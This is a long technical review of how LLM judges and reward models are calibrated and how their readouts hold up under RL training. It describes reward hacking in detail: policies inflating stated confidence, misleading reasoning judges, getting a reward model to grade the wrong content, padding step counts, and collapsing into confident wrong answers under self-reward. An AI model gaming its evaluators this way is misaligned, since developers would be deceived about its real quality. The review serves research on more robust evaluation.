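In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, reading the probability each model gave to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters, and adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

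They also asked the models whether a proposed answer was true or false, which is closer to a judge's task. The largest model was again well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Versions of these models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 (a temperature of 2.5) largely fixed this on three tests. This adjustment turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.80.

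OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after finetuning. On a set of four-option exam questions, the calibration error of GPT-4's letter probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Post-training had little effect on the model's accuracy on multiple-choice exams. Even so, 0.074 is lower than most errors researchers have measured for stated confidence.

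### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 on a group of questions where A is right 60% of the time and B is right otherwise. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which averages 0.696 here and would fall to 0.673 if the model lowered its probability for A to 0.60. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They argue that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn.

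A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. If the model chooses A with probability π, its expected reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π,

which is highest at π = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards always choosing A, although A is right only 60% of the time.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps training from pushing probabilities all the way to certainty. Under the known solution for RLHF, the log-odds of A over B become the reference model's log-odds plus (u_A − u_B)/γ, where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward gaps are proportional to the reference model's log-odds, training multiplies all the log-odds by the same number. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 turns a probability of 0.60 into 0.73 and 0.80 into 0.97, and a temperature of 2.5 reverses this exactly.

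This may be roughly why a single temperature worked for Kadavath and colleagues. If the reward also depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as length, the shift is no longer proportional and no temperature can undo it. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause this kind of damage.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their account in more than 650 evaluations, using a form of vote frequency. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while assistant versions were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and a version finetuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. Pretraining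 and finetuning on examples use the same loss, but DPO uses a different one.

Chain of thought also worsened calibration, even in pretrained models. On school maths, the models' most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the votes, so vote frequency was underconfident. A model usually can't predict its final answer before reasoning, so pretraining can't easily adjust those frequencies. A developer who counts a reasoning judge's votes therefore can't assume that pretraining has calibrated them.

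### Reasoning models trained on correctness

Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that this training makes models far too confident in wrong answers, and argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. Their method, DCPO, therefore gives separate rewards to the answer tokens and the stated confidence tokens.

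In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on either maths or code, rewarding only correctness. The table shows the model's accuracy and the calibration error of its stated confidence.

| Training | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths | 0.439 | 0.706 | 0.472 | 0.199 |
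| Code | Code | 0.455 | 0.581 | 0.418 | 0.182 |
| Code | Maths | 0.439 | 0.564 | 0.472 | 0.335 |
| Maths | Code | 0.455 | 0.495 | 0.418 | 0.315 |

Calibration error fell in every row, which seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, but the rise in accuracy probably explains much of the fall. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on maths was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 0.91 both before and after training on maths. In that case, the model became right more often while its stated confidence hardly changed, and it was still overconfident by about 20 percentage points after training. Qwen3-8B had also already been through post-training, so the "before" columns don't describe a purely pretrained model.

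DCPO did not clearly solve the problem in these experiments. Its calibration error was 0.217 on maths, no better than GRPO's, and 0.153 on code.

Fan and colleagues then changed only the readout, replacing the number that the GRPO model wrote with the expected value over its probabilities for the digits. The AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864 on maths and from 0.753 to 0.833 on code. The calibration error improved much less, from 0.199 to 0.192 on maths and from 0.182 to 0.155 on code. Sampling had hidden some of the model's ability to rank its answers, but the numbers were too high under both readouts.

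### Reward models that favour confident answers

Preference training can also teach a model to state high confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a PPO-trained model and a DPO-trained model with their earlier supervised versions. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, the supervised versions used a wider range of numbers, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave numbers near 10. Tian and colleagues' case for stated confidence in chat models therefore doesn't show that RLHF leaves stated confidence unharmed.

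To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to RewardBench answers and passed them to reward models. The models tended to give the same answer a higher reward when its confidence score was 7 to 10 than when it was 0 to 3, whether it was the good or bad answer in its pair. A policy can raise such a reward just by stating a higher confidence score.

Wording can also affect a reward model's score. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one open reward model scored plain statements highest, at 4.03 on average, followed by emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

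Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M finetunes the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached, using the loss

−log σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) − log σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high)),

where R is the reward, and "high" and "low" are the attached scores. This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s, scores the bare answer to get r̂, and compares that score with a running average r̄ of past scores:

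r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the policy states 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 gets a reward of 0.1 if the policy states 0.9, and 0.9 if it states 0.1.

On Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, both corrections gave lower calibration error than ordinary PPO across six datasets, with similar or better accuracy. On school maths, PPO-M lowered Llama's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Training with prompts that asked for confidence but with the ordinary reward model worked less well, so the corrected reward seems to matter.

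However, neither correction gives the policy an incentive to state its exact probability. The PPO-C reward is linear in s, so when a policy's expected score is above average, stating 1 maximizes its expected reward, even if it is only slightly more likely than not to be right. PPO-M similarly trains the policy on whether its confidence should be high or low, not on the exact value. The Brier rule avoids this problem but needs correctness labels, which PPO-C and PPO-M do not require.

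### Finetuning a judge to predict disagreement

Developers who finetune a judge usually train it to pick the better answer, as researchers did with a GPT-4-Turbo judge for debate. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained judges to state what share of raters would prefer answer B. They tried two methods, each with 50,000 labels.

In the supervised method, each of 5,000 pairs had ten votes. If seven favoured B, the judge learned to write 0.7. In the reinforcement-learning method, each of 50,000 pairs had one vote, and the judge's reward was one minus the Brier penalty for its stated probability. A single vote is a noisy label, but the judge still earns the highest average reward by stating the true share of votes for B.

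The table shows the calibration error and how often each judge agreed with the majority of ten votes on 1,000 held-out pairs.

| Readout | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Gemma-2-9B, agreement (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no reasoning | 0.118 | 77.7 | 0.185 | 67.2 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.087 | 78.9 | 0.169 | 72.4 |
| Frequency over 30 votes | 0.137 | 79.2 | 0.208 | 72.5 |
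| Answer-token probability | 0.129 | 80.7 | 0.210 | 73.8 |
| Answer-token probability, fitted temperature | 0.083 | 80.7 | 0.153 | 74.0 |
| Stated, supervised finetuning | 0.097 | 83.1 | 0.134 | 82.6 |
| Stated, reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 87.1 | 0.102 | 85.8 |

For Gemma, fitting one temperature gave a slightly lower calibration error than either kind of finetuning, but it couldn't improve the verdicts. Reinforcement learning raised Gemma's agreement with the majority by more than six points over the token probability, and on Qwen it improved both agreement and calibration. It also reduced position bias. Before finetuning, Qwen's stated preference stayed the same in only 50% of cases when the two answers were swapped, compared with 90% afterwards. The training data contained each pair in both orders, which probably helped.

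The two methods are hard to compare directly, even with equal budgets, because their data and losses differed. Reinforcement learning had ten times as many different pairs, and Li and colleagues credit this variety for its advantage. If the target is 0.7, supervised finetuning treats 0.6 and 0.1 as equally wrong digits, whereas the Brier reward penalizes 0.1 far more.

The "raters" were also all the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas. Good scores on held-out pairs therefore show that the judges learned to predict Gemini. On 1,000 comparisons labelled by people, the Gemma judge trained with reinforcement learning agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But Li and colleagues don't report how Gemma scored on these comparisons before finetuning, so it isn't clear how much the training helped. They also didn't use the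 judges to train a policy.

### Better rankings with worse probabilities

Finetuning on yes-or-no labels can improve a judge's ranking while making its probabilities worse. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) collected examples of reward hacking and honest work from several public datasets. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B to read a transcript and answer "YES" for hacking or "NO" for honest work, with no reasoning. They used the normalized probability of "YES" as the readout. In each of six experiments, they left one dataset out of training and tested on it.

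| Average over the six held-out datasets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.859 | 0.895 |
| ECE | 0.213 | 0.192 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| Log loss | 0.550 | 1.373 |

Log loss is the average penalty under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a judge is wrong in 15% of cases and gives each wrong verdict a probability of 0.999, those cases alone add about 1.04 to the average. A reader who looked only at ECE would have seen a small improvement and missed this change.

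The likely cause is that the training data was too easy for the judge. Its AUROC reached 0.997 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. Probabilities near 0 and 1 are appropriate for a judge that is nearly always right, but this judge apparently kept giving them on unfamiliar data.

The average also hides a large drop on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short tasks with exploitable scoring rules, where finetuning lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. Quan and colleagues therefore tried GRPO with that dataset held out. The judge reasoned, wrote a probability from 0 to 100, and received a reward of one minus the Brier penalty. Its AUROC on the held-out dataset rose by about 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

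This weakly suggests that reinforcement learning on a written probability does less damage. The two experiments differ in the loss, the readout and whether the judge reasons first, and the GRPO run covers just one held-out dataset. The judge also often failed to finish. Only 61% of its outputs contained a usable probability before training and 67.5% afterwards, and the rest counted as 0.5. Some of the gain may therefore come from completing more answers.

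### Why training one output changes another

A model's readouts all share most of its weights, so training one can change the others. For example, RLHF rewards whole chat answers, but it changed both the probabilities models assign to option letters and the confidence they state.

In Smolin and Wilder's account of belief, a model's answers to every question about a case depend on one hidden number z, and each question has its own constants α and β. If finetuning changes only the trained question's α and β, it recalibrates the answers to that question without changing the others. If it changes how the model arrives at z, every readout changes.

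*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's hidden states before and after training its stated confidence. The results suggest that the pretrained model already had an internal signal of uncertainty, and that training mainly changed how late layers turn that signal into a stated number. The same training would improve another readout format if that format depends on the same late layers, but otherwise might not.

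Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, which scores the number that the model writes. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered the calibration error of the expected digit value too, from 0.192 to 0.163 on maths and from 0.155 to 0.080 on code. Some transfer was to be expected, because both readouts come from the probabilities of the same digits.

Finetuning on one task can fail to transfer to another even when the readout stays the same. When Quan and colleagues finetuned their YES/NO judge on multiple-choice examples, its AUROC on open-ended transcripts fell from 0.783 to 0.492, about chance. Training on open-ended transcripts lowered the multiple-choice AUROC from 0.587 to 0.445. A developer who finetunes a judge on one kind of output should retest it on every readout and task that the training run will use.

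### When the judge stays fixed and the policy moves

A judge can lose its calibration without any change to its weights. Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions, 50 to easy problems and 50 to hard ones. The judge gives 0 to any solution in which it finds an error and 0.80 to every other solution. It can't tell an easy problem from a hard one, and some errors on hard problems escape it. (The numbers are invented.)

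| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 50 | 50 |
| Hard, correct | 10 | 20 |
| Hard, with an error the judge misses | 15 | 30 |
| Hard, with an error the judge finds | 25 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Share correct | 0.60 | 0.70 |

At the start, the judge gives 0.80 to 75 solutions, and 60 of them (80%) are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. Training then removes the errors the judge can find. On hard problems, correct solutions and solutions with missed errors earn the same reward, so both double in number and their ratio stays at two to three. At the end, the judge gives 0.80 to all 100 solutions, but only 70 are correct.

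The policy improved without learning to trick the judge. Overconfidence appeared because training removed one type of error and left the other. If the judge scored solutions with errors it missed slightly higher than correct ones, perhaps because they read more smoothly, further training could replace the 20 correct hard solutions as well. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, below its starting level.

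There is some evidence that answers become harder to judge as policies improve. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort a small model's answers into right and wrong more easily than a large model's. Developers who test a judge on an early policy may therefore overestimate how well it will judge later ones.

A trained readout can also be underconfident on tasks outside its training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained a head on trivia questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Its Brier score was 0.151 on trivia but 0.431 on a passage-completion task, where it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Always predicting 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Adding the passage task and others to the training data lowered the passage score to 0.108.

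A change in format may matter as much as a change in difficulty. Quan and colleagues tested judges without finetuning. Among the judges that covered every dataset, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on other material. The transcript datasets also had different tasks and labels, so length and tool use may not be the cause.

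These comparisons use different fixed sets of answers and don't follow one judge through a training run. The closest direct measurement comes from Fu and colleagues, who found that a head's predicted win rates stopped tracking another judge's verdicts once the predictions passed about 0.8.

### Recalibrating on fresh labels

The obvious remedy is to label some of the current policy's answers and refit the scale. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces a probability p with

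p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

and fits a and b to the labels. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested recalibration on fixed data. It used 1,000 labelled examples to fit several corrections to the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated when labelling texts. On a dataset about humour, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.329 to 0.031, but the Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235. Always stating 0.5 would score 0.25, which is barely worse, so the corrected confidence was well calibrated but nearly uninformative.

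Temperature scaling was much less effective. On a dataset about emotion, it left a calibration error of 0.351, compared with 0.005 for Platt scaling. A temperature can move a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5. These errors are consistent with a model that was right about 15% of the time and a temperature that pushed nearly every confidence to 0.5. A judge whose approvals are mostly wrong needs Platt scaling's constant b, which can move those confidences below 0.5.

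The number of labels needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. With 100 labels, an accuracy of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.046, so the drop from 0.80 in the example would be barely detectable. Checking ten levels of confidence that closely takes 1,000 labels, and repeating the check ten times during training takes 10,000. That is affordable if a program can verify the answers, but if experts must read each proof, the labels may cost more than the rest of the run.

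Recalibration also may not change what the policy learns. In the example, recalibrating on fresh labels would replace 0.80 with 0.70, but this rescaling wouldn't affect training with GRPO. The correction would help where the size of the number matters, as with soft labels or a threshold shared by different prompts, and the developer could see from it that accuracy was lagging behind the reward. Even a separate correction for hard problems, from 0.80 to 0.40, would still give correct solutions and solutions with missed errors the same score.

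To break that tie, the developer has to retrain the judge on the fresh labels so that it learns to recognize the errors it was missing. Whitehouse and colleagues found that training their judge on other models' answers didn't help the policy, which suggests that the labels should come from the current policy. But the person checking an answer may miss the same error the judge missed, in which case the new labels will contain that mistake too. Each round of retraining also changes the judge's weights, and so may shift its other readouts.

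## Which readouts hold up when a policy is trained against them?

A better readout can make training faster or more stable, but if a policy learns to write mistakes that the judge accepts as correct, every readout of that judge will reward them. Other failures come from the readout itself, and developers have fixed several of those without changing the judge.

### How training finds the evaluator's errors

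*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for an answer y as

J = r_true + B(y) + ε,

where r_true is the answer's real quality, B(y) is the combined effect of the judge's biases on that answer, and ε is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B instead of r_true.

Best-of-N selects for all three terms. Suppose quality and total error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer of 100 will score about 3.5 above average, but only half of that will be quality. If the error's standard deviation were 0.5, the top-scoring answer would score 2.8 above average, and 2.2 of that would be quality.

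The policy can learn to raise the bias B, because B depends on what the policy writes. It can't learn to raise the noise, which doesn't depend on its writing and mostly cancels over many samples. Quality also has a ceiling on many tasks. For example, a maths solution can't be better than correct. Once the policy has made the improvements it can find, any further rise in the score has to come from bias.

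The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. If the fabricated argument is easier to write, the policy is likely to find it first.

### Errors of belief and errors of readout

The table separates mistaken beliefs from four kinds of readout error.

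| Error | What happens | Can the policy learn to exploit it? | Does another readout of the same judge help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | The judge takes a wrong answer for a right one | Yes | No |
| Parsing | A program misreads the verdict, or the judge grades the wrong part of the output | Yes | Yes, or a stricter format check |
| Saturation | Good and bad answers get nearly the same score | Sometimes, if training magnifies a small bias | Yes, if it separates the answers |
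| Unbounded score | A few answers get enormous scores | Yes | Yes, if it has limits |
| Lucky vote | A bad answer happens to get favourable verdicts | No, but best-of-N can select it | Yes, or more votes |

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths against their own judgments, without reference answers and with reasoning suppressed. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%, which means the judge mistakenly believed many wrong answers. These answers also convinced judges from the Llama and Gemma families and judges with up to 14 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't specific to one model or one readout.

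Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the accuracy. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 percentage points, and the policy's gap reached 74. At 95% accuracy the gap could be at most 5 points, so this kind of hacking is most dangerous on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits maths judges that have had no examples or special training, and that the rewarded outputs were ordinary wrong solutions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that excessive doubts shared by judges become refusals in the trained model, even if the reward comes from a jury.

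A parsing error can be as simple as a badly chosen default reward. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a refusal earns 0, but an output to which the judge gives no valid label earns 0.5, so a policy that confuses the judge would do better than one that refuses. Giving unlabelled outputs 0 would remove that incentive without changing the judge.

Number formats lose information in subtler ways. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of an answer that deserves 3.8. A judge limited to whole numbers must write 4. A judge that writes decimals spreads its confidence over several tokens, so the probability of the first digit is a noisy measure of that confidence. The paper instead uses the expected score over the whole numbers.

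A "True" that the judge samples by luck matters less in training than it seems to. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common rubric reward in which the judge samples one "True" or "False" for each criterion, and each "True" earns a weight w. Sampling more votes or using the token probability would make this reward less noisy. But apart from the effects of GRPO's rescaling, it would still favour the same answers on average, including the misleading ones.

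### Proxy scores and gold-standard scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) established the usual design for experiments on this problem. A strong "gold-standard" evaluator stood in for human preferences and labeled the data used to train a weaker proxy. As the policy trained on the proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A penalty for moving away from the starting model brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

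Those experiments used reward models that didn't reason. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied the same design to judges with and without reasoning. Their gold-standard judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, rated answers on a scale from 0 to 9 across a broad mix of instructions. They used about 164,000 of these ratings to train judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

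The non-reasoning judges learned to output the rating directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and ratings, then trained on the ratings with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used each judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ran GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies on 1,000 new instructions.

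With non-reasoning judges, every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally gave a higher peak, but didn't prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty for moving away from the starting model, at four strengths with the largest judge, and it didn't prevent the fall either.

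With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from the best-known of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had learned to mislead the judge instead of carrying out the instructions. The judge's prompt already warned against such outputs, and further changes aimed at this behaviour didn't stop gpt-oss-120b from giving them high scores.

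The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored much lower.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers predicted these outcomes poorly. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's gold score in training |
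|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Falls after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point of agreement, but training policies against them led to opposite results. The difference came from training one judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. This likely gave that judge some of gpt-oss-120b's mistaken beliefs, so a policy trained to mislead it also misled gpt-oss-120b. If so, the rising gold score partly reflects errors that the small judge shares with gpt-oss-120b.

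### Can reasoning be separated from the readout?

Liu and colleagues used the same formula for reasoning and non-reasoning judges, the expected score over the ratings from 0 to 9, so the formula can't be the reason the two led to different results. But the reasoning judges' scores were probably closer to whole numbers, because a chain of thought narrows the distribution over ratings.

In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge gave hard verdicts on pairs of the policy's answers, and each answer's reward was its win rate against the others in its GRPO group. As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, while the one trained with the reasoning judge got high gold scores, partly by misleading judges. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

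The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning judges therefore doesn't depend on expected scores. But the second experiment also replaced ratings with comparisons, and neither experiment trained policies on two readouts of the same judge. It remains unclear whether another readout, such as an average over several chains of thought, would have delayed the deception.

### One reward model, several formulas

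In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) changed how they converted one evaluator's judgments into a reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter evaluator to explain and mark each step of a maths solution, then give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They used this evaluator to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions per problem.

When the final verdict alone was the reward, the policy earned the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, but its test accuracy was near zero because it had learned to make the reward model grade something other than the assigned problem. Training with a simpler reward model, which gave only a verdict and did not grade solution steps, worked until about step 400 and then suddenly collapsed.

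A format check prevented this by rewarding an output only if it had exactly one final answer and no text after it. With the check, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 29.7% to 41.1%, compared with 38.0% for a policy rewarded by an answer key. The judge's beliefs hadn't changed, so the earlier failure was mainly in the interface between the policy's output and the judge.

Adding the step marks to the reward created new problems. One formula was

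reward = 0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y,

where k is the number of steps marked correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise. Suppose a wrong solution has two steps marked incorrect. If it has 10 steps, it earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the policy splits the same work into 40 steps and still has only two marked incorrect, it earns 0.38. Solutions did get longer during training, and one problem that took 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 by step 270. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

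Another formula normalized the step rewards by the number of steps, and without a penalty the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. The best formula, which reached 44.0%, reinforced only steps marked correct in solutions that scored above average and discouraged only steps marked incorrect in solutions that scored below average. It too led to longer and longer solutions unless the developers penalized step count.

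Accuracy on fixed solutions was again a misleading guide to which reward model would work better in training. The reward model that wrote explanations scored 65.7 on a test of finding the first wrong step, slightly below the 67.5 of a version that marked steps without explaining. But training against the version with explanations led to 41.1% accuracy, compared with 34.0% for the other, with the format check and the final verdict as the readout for both.

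### When the policy grades itself

Some methods use the policy as its own evaluator. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo et al., 2025) samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Shafayat et al. (2025) also rewarded a model for agreeing with itself on reasoning problems.

Rewarding a policy's most common answer can raise accuracy early in training by making the policy give that answer more often. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, a policy gives the right answer in 60% of its samples. On the other 30, it gives the right answer in 20% of samples and the same wrong answer in 60%. A single sample is then right 48% of the time. If the policy learns to always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, the same as a majority vote before training.

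After that, the reward contains no information about which answers are right. The policy gets full reward on the 30 questions it always gets wrong, and could get full reward everywhere by giving the same answer to every question. Anything it learned on one question could still help on another, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that training did not beat the student model's own vote.

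Token-level confidence is a more direct form of self-evaluation. Entropy minimization rewards a policy for low entropy (−Σ p log p) in its next-token probabilities. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses a related measure called self-certainty, which is higher when the probabilities are more concentrated.

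Majority voting uses only final answers, so it works only when a program can compare them. Token-level confidence works for any text, but a policy can raise it by writing more predictably without changing its answers. Both rewards are highest for a policy that is completely certain, whether it is right or wrong.

Rahman and colleagues tried both methods on maths. Training on the majority answer of 16 samples at first worked as well as training on an answer key, but it collapsed after about 150 steps because the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers. With Intuitor, the reward also rose steadily while accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps, and the policy became confidently wrong. These results come from one family of policies and give no reason to think either readout lasts longer than the other.

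Self-evaluation doesn't always go wrong so quickly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, rewarding the student's own vote produced as much gain as using an answer key, and it didn't pass on an outside judge's blind spots. *RLPR* (2025) calls self-reward methods surprisingly effective but notes that they may restrict exploration. Its own method uses the policy's token probabilities more safely, by rewarding reasoning that makes a known reference answer more likely. Certainty about a wrong answer therefore lowers the reward, but the method requires reference answers.

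### The same judge with different readouts

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of readouts during training. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges whether it wrote a given answer, and the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gets a higher reward when the judge attributes the policy's answer to itself. Correct answers were more likely to convince the judge, even though it wasn't asked about correctness.

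Before the main experiments, the researchers compared four ways of reading the judge's output. Here p is the normalized probability of "yes". They kept the policy, judge and training settings the same, sampled four answers per question, and trained for 374 updates on school maths and on Python programming. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, at the better of two checkpoints.

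| Readout | Maths | Programming | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, log p | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Probability, p | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Binary verdict, 1 if p > 0.5 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The first three readouts rank answers in the same order, so any real difference between them comes from the spacing of the rewards. The starting policy's answers had an average p of only 0.32 on maths and 0.35 on programming. At these low values, log-probability gives extra weight to differences between weak answers, which may have helped. Ties probably made the binary verdict less effective, because all four answers to a question could easily fall below 0.5.

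The evidence is thin, though, with one training run per readout and about 300 test questions per subject. The means have standard errors of about 2 points, so only the 6-point gap between log-probability and the binary verdict is more than twice its likely standard error. The runs were also too short to show which readout a policy would take longest to exploit.

Longer runs used only log-probability, with three runs in each of four subjects. Accuracy rose in all 12, but there were early signs of trouble. Between the first and second pass through the questions, the average p rose in every run, while accuracy fell in two, including a 3.9-point drop in one maths run. On database queries, the average p for wrong answers rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49.

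The same study asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether each answer was correct and used the log-probability of "yes" as the reward. Policies trained this way were about as accurate as those trained on true correctness, scoring 71.7% against 69.0% on common-sense questions, 68.9% against 71.9% on maths, and 45.7% against 47.0% on programming. On database queries, one of three runs scored zero because the test program rejected the format of nearly all its answers. The judge didn't penalize that format, so the zero score reflects a parsing failure in the test more than a policy that learned to fool its judge.

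In another experiment, the judge was GPT-5 Mini, which didn't provide token probabilities and instead voted ten times on each answer. The reward for m favourable votes was log((m + 1) / 12), which runs from −2.48 to −0.09 and avoids an infinite penalty when there are no favourable votes. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points on common-sense questions, 6.9 on programming and 15.6 on database queries. It fell by 22.7 points on maths, where the policy again drifted into a format the test rejected. Both the judge and the readout had changed, so these results can't show whether votes are better or worse than log-probabilities.

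Finer readouts aren't always better. They had only a partial advantage over binary verdicts in the experiments by Su and colleagues and in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that coarser scores work better for reward-model heads, which often give different scores to equally good answers. Its method runs a head several times with random parts of the network switched off and uses the results to sort scores into discrete levels. Policies trained on these levels performed better and hacked the reward less than policies trained on the original scores.

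These findings are compatible. Extra levels help when they correspond to real differences in quality, but the third decimal place of a head's score may reflect only wording or length. The discretization result also shows that a developer can reduce reward hacking without retraining the head, as does the earlier finding by Fu and colleagues that a bounded score prevents some collapses.

### Ensembles, conservative scores and early stopping

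An ensemble combines several evaluators, so a policy has to find errors that most of them share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* cites earlier experiments in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, partly because their members made the same mistakes. Zhou tested an ensemble of judges from three model families that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the policy had learned to write. Training directly against the ensemble didn't solve the problem, and neither did using stronger judges or prompting the judge to redo the calculation.

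Conservative scores lower the reward when evaluators disagree. One example is a strict ensemble, and another is the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Both help against errors that only some evaluators make, but neither penalizes a wrong answer that all of them confidently accept.

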